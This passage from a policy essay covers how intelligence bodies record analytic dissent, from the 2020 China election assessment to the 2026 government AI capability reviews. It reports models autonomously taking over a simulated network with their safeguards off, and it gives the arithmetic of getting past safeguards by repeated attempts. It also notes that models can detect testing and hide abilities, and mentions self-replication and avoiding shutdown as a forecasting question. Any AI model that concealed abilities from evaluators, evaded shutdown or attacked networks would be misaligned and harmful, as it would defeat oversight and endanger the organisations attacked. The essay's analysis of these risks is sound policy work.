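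ODNI's regular evaluators examined the finished papers from January to October 2020 and found no evidence of politicisation, but Zulauf found it in the e-mails, drafts and interviews. This is the clearest evidence that ratings of finished papers can miss a suppressed disagreement. It also weakens Zulauf's own assurance, based on surveys and evaluations, that politicisation is rare.

The complaint procedure worked, but slowly and with some luck. Nearly all the analysts who came forward had asked their managers for help without success. The ombuds offices of three agencies then took the matter to Zulauf, whose report is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the election. When Zulauf told Ratcliffe that he and other leaders had broken the law and the directives, Zulauf had a signed resignation letter ready in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead let the report go out unchanged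 and accepted its recommendations, including that ODNI expressly forbid back-channel intimidation to suppress dissent. Zulauf's precaution still shows that the ombuds is not very independent of the Director, even though the directive provides for that independence.

### The declassified files of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 President Trump gave a televised speech on election security and released a large collection of declassified documents. The White House's *Election Integrity* page accused members of the "Deep State" of suppressing information about the extent of "China's sinister election meddling". According to the White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2026), Trump directed the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to investigate how officials had hidden intelligence from him, and criminal charges could follow.

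The Associated Press' *Trump says these documents prove his false claims of election fraud* (2026) pointed out that the minority view had already been public for more than five years, and found no evidence in the files that China or anybody else had manipulated votes. Other warnings about China circulated inside the government in 2020. An August assessment in the release judged that China preferred Trump to lose. Just Security notes that a July CIA article on Chinese cyber activity against campaign and election-related targets went to cleared readers across the national security agencies.

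Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS analysis, answers "No, not at all" to whether there was a cover-up and sees an ordinary professional debate. She is right about the released emails but too generous about the episode as a whole, because CIA managers tried and failed to stop the October memo, which the council published. Trying to block one memo is an abuse, but it does not come close to hiding China's activities from the President and the public.

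The meaning of two documents about the NSA depends heavily on context. In one, an email, NSA staff wrote that they had "deliberately massaged" an item for the President's daily brief to avoid direct links to the election. The White House presents this as an admission of hiding intelligence. Harding reads it as a way to avoid the extra review required for anything about elections, while leaving the subject to a later joint report. Either way, the President would have received an item with the connection removed. The White House describes the other document as an NSA analyst's account of a March 2020 meeting at which the agency's deputy director blocked a report on foreign targeting of US elections because he feared it would brand the NSA as part of the "deep state". If the account is accurate, the agency withheld intelligence because it was afraid of the administration, which is nearly the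 opposite of plotting against it.

The White House also went further than Porter, who had alleged influence but expressly agreed that no information suggested China had tried to interfere with election processes. The White House called China's actions "interference". In a later fact sheet, the White House (2026) defended the word by pointing out that the agencies' definition includes voter registration, and that China had bought, stolen or hacked as many as 220 million voter records. But the agencies had used practically the same definition in 2021, when they reported that Russian hackers had taken some voter data and judged that the operation was probably not focused on the election. Taking voter data is therefore not automatically interference under the definition, and calling it interference requires evidence of what the data was for.

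The fact sheet adds that the intelligence agencies had approved the factual statements from their documents that Trump used in the speech. Such a check can catch a misquotation, but it does not ensure that the audience learns that the quoted view was a minority one, or that the majority held the opposite view with high confidence. To ensure that, the agencies would also have to approve the selection of statements, and the White House does not claim that they did.

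Analysts will also notice that, although CIA managers pressured the dissenters in 2020, the 2026 criminal investigation is more likely to threaten officials who had supported the main judgement or edited the papers. Protecting only the minority in a dispute would not have helped those officials.

### The Venezuela memorandum

By the spring of 2025, the Trump administration had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Its justification depended on ties between the gang and the Venezuelan government. In a memorandum that April, the National Intelligence Council reported that American agencies had found no coordination between the two, according to ABC News's *Trump's latest rejection of intelligence assessments reflects a long distrust*. The council released the memorandum the following month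 in response to an open records request.

The memorandum recorded a partial disagreement by the FBI, whose analysts accepted the general finding but thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel to the United States. Including this was useful because it showed which part of the administration's claim had some support inside the intelligence community, and how much narrower that part was than the whole claim. Some officials can help a gang without the government directing it, so anyone who cited the FBI's view as proof of government control would have been using the dissent to support a claim the dissenters had not made.

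In May Tulsi Gabbard, as Director, removed the two senior CIA officers who led the council. ABC News attributes this to their perceived opposition to Trump. In a June 2026 Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah, an unnamed intelligence official instead said that the two had a history of politicising intelligence and had created a "toxic work environment" documented by a workforce survey. The official supplied no evidence for either charge.

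The two leaders lost their posts soon after their council contradicted the President. The timing does not prove that they were removed because of the memorandum, and a survey could in principle support the complaint about the workplace. But other analysts had to judge by what they could see, and that could make them cautious even if the official explanation is true. Their caution would extend to main judgements, which a right to dissent does not protect.

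At about the same time, Gabbard ordered the council to move to her headquarters, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard moves production of President's Daily Brief from CIA* (2025). She also took over assembling the President's Daily Brief, which CIA staff had produced. Officials said moving the brief would allow faster responses to questions. Beth Sanner, who had overseen the brief in Trump's first term, predicted that the move would separate ODNI from the people doing most of the work and could give the CIA more control.

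### When an agency stays out

Relations between ODNI and the CIA got much worse. In April 2025 Gabbard had set up a task force, the Director's Initiatives Group, to look for politicisation and declassify documents. People familiar with the dispute told Reuters that the CIA thought the group was bypassing the normal rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while ODNI officials thought the CIA was blocking the group's access. At one point the CIA stopped publishing the council's reports on a distribution service it controls. A US official described this as a "processing issue" that lasted a few hours.

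The more serious consequence was that the CIA, which had been the main author of the council's assessments, stopped co-authoring them in 2025. Reuters reported this in greater detail in November 2026, in a story carried by NDTV. The CIA still shared intelligence and worked on some of the council's reports, but its analysts concentrated on their own assessments. Two people familiar with the matter said the council had slowed its production, and five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments since the change had focused on the war in Iran.

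The official replies are hard to reconcile with this. A CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully" in producing assessments through the council, and an ODNI official said that output had stayed close to its historic trend. Both statements could be accurate if "participates" includes commenting on other people's drafts and if the trend counts short papers. Neither organisation published figures. One US intelligence official said that the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments again in recent months, according to the Reuters extract in the Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. Jay Clayton, who became Director in August, reportedly values the council more than Gabbard did. The worst of the dispute may be over, but the evidence for this is thin.

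Clayton inherited a smaller office. Griffin reports that Gabbard claimed to have dismissed about 30 per cent of ODNI's workforce, some 500 people. Bill Pulte, who ran the office for a few weeks after she left, announced a further cut of about 30 per cent, but The New York Times questioned how much of it had taken place. With fewer people, the council has less time to press an agency for its view or to argue over wording.

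The council must include agencies' alternative views in an NIE, but it can print only the views it knows about. If the CIA has not read the draft, or has read it and declined to take a position, there is no CIA dissent to record, and a reader may well take its absence for agreement.

Suppose the CIA disagrees with one in five of the council's main judgements and, when it takes part, records three quarters of those disagreements. If it took part in a paper and there is no dissent, the chance that it nevertheless disagrees is

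> (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = about 6 per cent

If the CIA did not take part, the missing dissent provides no information and the chance remains 20 per cent. A reader who does not know who took part cannot tell the two papers apart.

The CIA can still put its view in its own papers. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, worries that officials will then listen to whichever agency they prefer. Those officials would not need to misrepresent a dissent, because no joint paper would show that the other agencies disagreed.

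The front page of the 2020 election assessment listed the organisations that had drafted and coordinated it. An easy, partial remedy would be for the council to do this in every paper and also list the agencies that were asked for a view but did not give one. A note that the CIA did not take part is a poor substitute for the CIA's judgement, but it would at least keep readers from assuming that the agency agreed.

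Such a list would not help with analysts who take part but keep their conclusions to themselves. Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say what subjects those assessments would have covered, and three people cannot establish how common this is. If the officials are right, the missing judgements will not appear in recorded dissents, the ombuds's yearly count of complaints or the drafts that an inquiry might later examine.

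## Where analysts can disagree about dangerous AI capabilities

Governments can test many AI systems more or less directly, whereas the analysts who argued about Soviet missiles and Iraqi tubes could not obtain the weapon and test it. A government can ask a domestic company for access to a new model, or download a published one, and run a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the system can do. If a foreign model is secret, analysts have to infer its abilities from indirect evidence, as they did with Soviet missiles in 1960.

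Officials usually want answers that direct testing can't provide by itself, such as whether criminals will soon be able to break into power companies. Getting from a test result to such an answer takes several further judgements, and analysts who accept all the data can disagree about each of them.

### The network test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, and a model had to take control of the research part without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers had not planted a way in. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the National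 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on network defence, had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

Two models from the American company OpenAI found one anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, taking a median of 42.6 hours, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, finished an easier simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts.

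The conditions matter as much as the results. Most of the conditions below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Condition of the test | Compared with attacking a real company |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off | Easier than with the public version |
| No security team was watching or responding | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier than starting from outside |
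| One Windows protection was off, and the patches predated September 2026 | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| Nobody steered the models | Harder |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a statement about the models, since a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve their performance. But four of the test conditions made the network easier to take over than many real ones, so attacks on defended companies could succeed less often. Someone who quotes the phrase without the conditions could easily suggest otherwise.

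### What the results leave open

Analysts can disagree about **whether the test was valid**. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs on a network, its true success rate on that network is above 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). The runs provide much less information about other networks, because they all used the same network with the same setup error.

The error also changed what AISI was measuring. The models still had no login credentials, but they began from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise", in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Analysts who think attackers usually get a foothold somehow will see little reason to discount the result, while those who think getting in is the hard part will discount it heavily. AISI plans to test both starting positions next time,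 which should show who is right.

A model can also score well because it saw the answers during training. OpenAI switched to a newer set of test problems for GPT-6 Astra because of this worry. That worry hardly applies to Zero Energy, which was new and had no published solution.

Analysts can disagree about whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a system's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, an effort known as elicitation. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a model may fail only because the testers gave up too early.

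The token limit alone can determine whether a model succeeds at a test. Tokens are the small pieces of text in which developers measure a model's work. AISI had earlier estimated cyber ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The fastest run cost about $50, so it presumably used around 20 million. Under the old limit, the model would probably have failed every time, and analysts could have concluded that the network was safe from it.

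Analysts can disagree about whether success in a simulation carries over to real conditions. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Both points are fair, and they favour opposite conclusions. A company with old equipment and nobody on duty at night may be an easier target than Zero Energy, while a bank with a good security team may be much harder.

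The security company Irregular also got mixed results when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on problems labelled "hard", against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any problem in the top category, and GPT-6 Astra scored no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the "hard" problems than on the "medium" ones (30 per cent), so labels that make sense to people may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

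Wording can produce a dispute of its own here. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against "hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal. Whether Zero Energy qualifies depends on whether a network can be hardened with nobody guarding it. OpenAI at first wrote of Astra only that it "cannot rule out" this level. An analyst who thinks the chance is 5 per cent can sign that sentence, and so can one who thinks it is 70. (The company now puts both Astra models in the category.)

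**How much the system helps a given attacker.** Researchers call this "uplift". AISI did not measure it for people using the Astra models. Suppose a model raises a skilled group's chance of breaking into a certain kind of company from 40 to 60 per cent, and a novice's from 0.5 to 10 per cent. The group gains more percentage points, but the novice's chance rises twentyfold. If 100 such groups and 10,000 novices each try once, the model adds 20 break-ins by the groups and 950 by the novices. Two analysts who argue about whether the uplift is "significant" may have different attackers in mind. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. That likelihood is clear, but separate likelihoods for each type of attacker would be more useful.

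The same gap exists in biology and chemistry. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biochemical misuse. It also calls for studies that measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, because a model that answers questions well may not be much help in making a weapon. An analyst who has seen only benchmark scores and one who has watched novices struggle in a laboratory could reach very different judgements.

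Analysts can disagree about whether a model's behaviour under test predicts its behaviour in use. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then hide an ability or behave unusually well. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. These problems do little to undermine the Zero Energy successes, because a model can't fake taking over a network. They cast more doubt on tests in which a model fails or behaves well.

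Safeguards also complicate the forecast. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts are probably not independent, and the company may close the account before the twentieth. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards stop most attackers or only those who give up after a few attempts.

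**How soon the capability will spread.** Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a comparable open-weight model might appear between February and November 2027. Haigh also expects open-weight models to have this capability during 2027. The February-to-November range assumes that the lag on common benchmarks also applies to long attacks on networks, which analysts could reasonably doubt.

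Forecasts of how fast AI cyber capabilities will improve have been poor so far. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could handle, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, an eight-month doubling time gives an eightfold increase and a 4.7-month one gives about 34-fold. AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If anyone at the institute had disagreed on record, that person's next forecast would deserve some attention.

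**What unseen foreign models can do.** Analysts can usually treat the best open-weight model as the minimum a foreign state has, because any state can download it. They can disagree about how much further a secret programme has got. Their evidence may include chip purchases, large data centres, recruitment and published research, all of which fit both a commercial project and a military one.

Attacks are also evidence, but they are hard to interpret. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, more AI-assisted attacks were reported to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The rise could reflect better models, more attackers or more alert victims, and a count of reports doesn't show whether the attackers used a secret model or a public one. A lack of evidence doesn't count for much either. The failure to find launch sites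 in 1960 was informative because a Soviet missile needed a large site and a railway, whereas somebody can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, described the agency's focus on AI's "unprecedented leaps" and said that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" in a speech reported in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. For an agency like hers, testing a domestic model is useful partly as a guide to what a foreign model might do in a year.

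### A sample judgement and dissent

A joint assessment should not try to record all of these disputes. The example below covers only the dispute about defended networks. **Both statements are invented**, as are the panel, its members and their probabilities, but the test results the statements cite are real.

The panel's question is whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and no human help, would take over at least five of ten networks similar to Zero Energy if each had a competent security team on duty. Testers would have to run the exercise by the end of 2027.

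The invented main judgement:

> The model would likely (65 per cent) take over at least five of the ten networks. The panel has moderate confidence in this judgement. In AISI's test the model succeeded in all 12 runs by a route that nobody had planted, and an older model from the same company never succeeded. The panel expects a model that can solve unfamiliar problems this way would often finish before a security team understood what was happening. The panel would lower its estimate to 35 per cent if a team stopped the model in most runs of a repeat test on Zero Energy.

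The invented dissent:

> The member from the network defence agency judges this unlikely (25 per cent), with moderate confidence. The member accepts all of AISI's results and accepts that the extra starting access does not explain them away. But nobody was looking for an intruder during the tests, and the median run took more than 15 hours. A second evaluator found no improvement in a closely related model's ability to evade detection. The member would raise the estimate to 65 per cent if the model succeeded in most runs of a repeat test against a security team.

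The two statements agree on what happened in the test and differ about what a security team would add. A simple model makes the difference more exact. If a team has a chance *h* of catching the intruder in any given hour, and the attack takes *T* hours, the chance that the attack succeeds is

> P = (1 − h)^T

With *T* at 15.4 hours, a team with a 2 per cent chance per hour of catching the intruder loses 73 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent per hour, it loses 20 per cent of the time. The break-even point is about 4.4 per cent per hour. Real teams don't have a constant chance of noticing things, and a model told to stay hidden might work more slowly or more carefully. Still, the panel can now ask people who run security teams how likely they are to notice an intruder in a given hour, which is a much easier question than whether AI is dangerous.

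Each side's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it would hold after each possible result of the repeat test, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose the panel, now at 65 per cent, sees a 40 per cent chance that a team would stop the model in most runs, and would then lower its estimate to 35. It must rise to 85 if the team fails, because 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 85 = 65. Suppose the dissenter, now at 25 per cent, sees an 80 per cent chance that the team would succeed, and would then go down to 15. The dissenter must go up to 65 if the team fails, because 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25. The gap between them is 40 points now and would be 20 after either result, so the repeat test would halve the disagreement. The rest presumably concerns how similar the ten networks would be to the first.

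### An attempt to find the cruxes of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions of this kind in a real dispute over whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about this in a 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people from the two sides for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the "sceptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with very good records on short-range questions.

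The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The median estimates hardly moved towards each other:

| Group | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not credit the other side's arguments even for these small changes.

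A single combined number would be nearly useless because it depends so much on the method of averaging. The plain average of the two final medians is about 10 per cent, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 per cent. ODNI's probability words don't help either, because the scale starts at 1 per cent and the sceptics' estimate is lower than that.

The participants then searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The question was also ambiguous. Copying itself onto rented computers is much easier for a model than breaking into a secure data centre and running there, so a "yes" based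 on the first might not persuade someone who had the second in mind.

Most of the disagreement concerned later decades and more general beliefs. The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely catastrophes happen and expected change to be gradual enough for people to respond. The concerned group gave more weight to what would be new about machines more capable than people. Their forecasts were much closer over a longer period and for a wider set of harms. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in the next thousand years was 40 per cent, and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The 2100 figures alone would suggest that the sceptics considered AI practically harmless. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours highlighted the sceptics' long-range concern as one of many thought-provoking conclusions in *Why experts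 and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

*Risk Analysis* later published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. By September 2025 it was clear that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that then occurred, according to a secondary source, The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This is a good reason to trust the forecasters less about the speed of progress, but it has less bearing on their estimate of catastrophe, which they expected near-term evidence to change very little.

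The invented network dispute is narrow, and one affordable test could settle half of it. By contrast, an intelligence panel that asked its members for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century would record their disagreement faithfully but learn very little about what evidence to collect next.

### How the International AI Safety Report presents disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest official review of the evidence. More than 100 independent experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments and international bodies. The 2026 edition mostly records disagreement in the running text, as the views of "some" experts and "others". It reports that opinions about a loss of human control over AI vary widely, and that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones while others expect widespread automation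 to reduce employment and wages considerably. It also describes gaps in the evidence on each topic, which helps readers see why experts can't yet settle a question.

This is closer to an analysis of alternatives than to recorded dissent. A minister can learn that a dispute exists and often roughly what it is about. But "some experts" might be three people or half the field, and the minister usually can't tell who they are, what probability they would give or what would change their minds. The writers leave out names because they are summarising a large body of research by other people, and a name beside every objection would make the text very long. For the few judgements that governments are most likely to act on, though, a range of estimates from the writers themselves would add a great deal and take up little space.

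Bengio and colleagues intend the Singapore Consensus to complement that review, and they welcome the "high level of expert agreement on research priorities" among its more than 100 contributors. This agreement is useful for deciding what to fund. But it provides hardly any evidence about how far the contributors agree on the danger, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent could both sign the same list of things worth studying.

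## Whether government AI assessments could record dissent

As of December 2026, at least four US government bodies do some of the work of assessing what AI systems can do. The intelligence agencies' rules on dissent clearly cover only part of that work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models and relies on voluntary agreements with American developers. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a think-tank paper sympathetic to the Trump administration, CAISI has the government's highest concentration of AI talent but only 20 to 30 full-time employees. It has received $30 million since its founding in 2024, compared with more than $330 million for its British counterpart.

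The NSA has its own AI Security Center. Since June 2026, its director has also had the leading role in deciding which new models are powerful enough for a government review of their hacking abilities.

The wider intelligence community mostly studies foreign AI, and covers it publicly in ODNI's annual threat assessment.

In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its most visible work so far has been on policy, such as deadlines for companies to hire outside auditors.

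### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days for two tasks:

- They had to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
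- They had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing. An earlier version provided for 90 days of access, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

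The NSA's director makes the determination "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. It is somewhat unclear whether this means setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads the order as giving the director the final decision on each model. Like Walter Bedell Smith's 1950 rules for national estimates, the order makes one official responsible for the answer, but it gives the advisers no right to a dissenting footnote.

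The Commerce Department has less say than the Pentagon. The head of its standards institute, which houses CAISI, consults on the design of the process but is not on the list for the determination, and the order does not mention CAISI. A CAISI engineer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model therefore has no published way to record that view. Neither does an analyst who thinks a model is dangerous mainly because of what it could teach people about pathogens, since the benchmarking covers only cyber abilities.

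The agencies finished the framework by the deadline, at the beginning of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

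On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is now voluntary in name only. That dispute is more about power than analysis, but somebody presumably judged how dangerous these models were, and nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI and the NSA agreed.

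Some of the complaints bear directly on dissent. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. If that is right, it may be a bigger obstacle than the missing footnote, because CAISI and the NSA could each report on the same model without mentioning that the other disagreed, as the CIA did when reporting on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

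### No rule, or no public rule

The public evidence is not enough to conclude that the government has no rule for recording disagreement about AI.

| Body or work | Published rule on disagreement | What may exist out of sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's evaluations | Apparently none; Congress has not authorised CAISI by statute | An internal practice |
| NSA-led reviews of new models | None in the order | A clause in the classified benchmarking process or the unpublished framework |
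| Intelligence assessments of foreign AI | Directive 203 asks analysts to report significant differences; the law requires alternative views only in NIEs | Dissents in classified papers |
| Clayton's task force | Apparently none | Terms of reference |

Directive 203 is hard to apply to the NSA and the task force because it covers intelligence papers, not everything that intelligence officials do. If the NSA wrote an assessment of a Chinese model, its analysts would have to follow the directive. A decision that an American model has crossed a threshold looks more like an administrative act, even if the same people make it. Similarly, a task force paper on foreign AI would probably fall under the directive, but advice to the President about auditors would not.

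If the framework has no clause on disagreement, the agencies need to write one. If it has an unpublished one, the White House could release that clause alone. A sentence such as "an agency that disagrees with the determination may attach its reasons" would reveal nothing about the benchmarks to a foreign hacker.

### What the bills would change

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would probably do the most for dissent, but mainly through a section that has nothing to do with AI. Section 603 would write analytic standards into law, including a duty to bring "significant differences in analytic judgment" to readers' attention. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May. In its Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026),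 it describes section 603 simply as codifying Directive 203, but the new text is stricter:

- Papers "shall" report significant differences, where the directive has "should".
- Analysts would lose the general permission to apply the standards in whatever manner suits a paper's purpose and deadline.
- Most papers would need a section explaining their tradecraft, which would have to cover differences between analysts. Papers under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt from this section, though not from the duty itself.

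The bill doesn't define "significant". It also applies only to papers in which an intelligence agency uses several types of intelligence, which excludes CAISI and probably a bare benchmark score from the NSA.

Two of the AI provisions could help indirectly. Section 704 would have the NSA's AI Security Center offer a test-bed where outside researchers could test models before release, if the developers agreed. Other federal agencies could use it at cost. An agency could then base a dissent on evidence from its own tests, where otherwise it could do little more than reinterpret the NSA's results. The bill would also let researchers publish, except where they had to protect classified or proprietary information.

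The committee also wants the Director of National Intelligence, through the National Intelligence Council, to report on the risks at least 90 days before the government licenses an export of AI technology such as advanced chips or model weights. The council would work with the CIA, the NSA and others. These reports would become regular joint assessments of AI, but they would not be NIEs, so the existing legal duty to include alternative views would not apply. The requirement would have to come from section 603. Even then, readers would not see the CIA's disagreement if the agency stayed out of the drafting, as it did with the council's assessments from 2025.

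### A Pentagon cell and two foresight hubs

A more specialised proposal came from the House in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an analytical cell under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The cell would continuously track the progress of China and other adversaries towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the amendment defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. It would produce classified assessments at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, including estimates of when they will reach certain capabilities.

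The staff would need expertise in Chinese military modernisation, AI and intelligence analysis. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI preparedness would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience. The Pentagon would also have to arrange rotations of at least 90 days at leading AI companies and laboratories.

Harrigan would have the cell coordinate with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies to get "timely access to classified reporting". The agencies would supply evidence, but the text does not give them a right to review the draft or object to it, and does not require anyone to record dissent. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency might learn only from the finished paper that the cell had read the same reports differently.

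The cell's position would make this worse. The official in charge of it also leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so an alarming assessment of China could help that official's budget, much as high missile forecasts suited the Air Force in 1960. The cell would also recommend countermeasures and changes to export controls, which mixes analysis with policy. Its assessments might still be right, but readers would have more reason than usual to want another agency's view beside them.

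One sentence would fix most of the problem. **This wording is invented:**

> Each assessment shall name any consulted agency that disagrees with a major judgment, and give that agency's estimate and reasons.

The amendment would already help in one way, by requiring the Pentagon to maintain definitions of different tiers of AGI. If the CIA expected China to reach a certain tier in 2029 and the cell expected 2027, both would at least be forecasting the same thing.

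Harrigan submitted the amendment for the 2027 defence bill to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. It is unclear what happened to the amendment after that, so the cell may not have been agreed or set up.

The 2026 defence act had already provided for an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, who are to study the path towards AGI, including adversaries' progress, and report to Congress in early 2027. The committee could record disagreement in that report, but the act does not appear to require it. A steering committee is also an odd place for analytic dissent because its members run parts of the department. A reader might find it hard to tell whether a dissenting member doubts a claim about Chinese progress or objects to somebody's programme.

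The America First Policy Institute proposes building up two existing offices as "hubs of strategic foresight". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would get $50 million to $100 million a year and write a quarterly report on international AI competition, with a classified annex, for senior officials and congressional leaders. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, created in 2025, would get legal authorisation and more influence over other agencies. The institute does not suggest how either office should report disagreement.

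Its proposal would still be fairly well suited to recording dissent. The Bureau of Emerging Threats works closely with the State Department's intelligence bureau, which has long experience of writing dissenting footnotes, so the two hubs could be required to comment on each other's reports. A quarterly schedule would also build a record quickly. If each report contained five dated forecasts, an official would have 20 to score from a year's reports once the dates had passed.

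### Footnotes in a United Nations report

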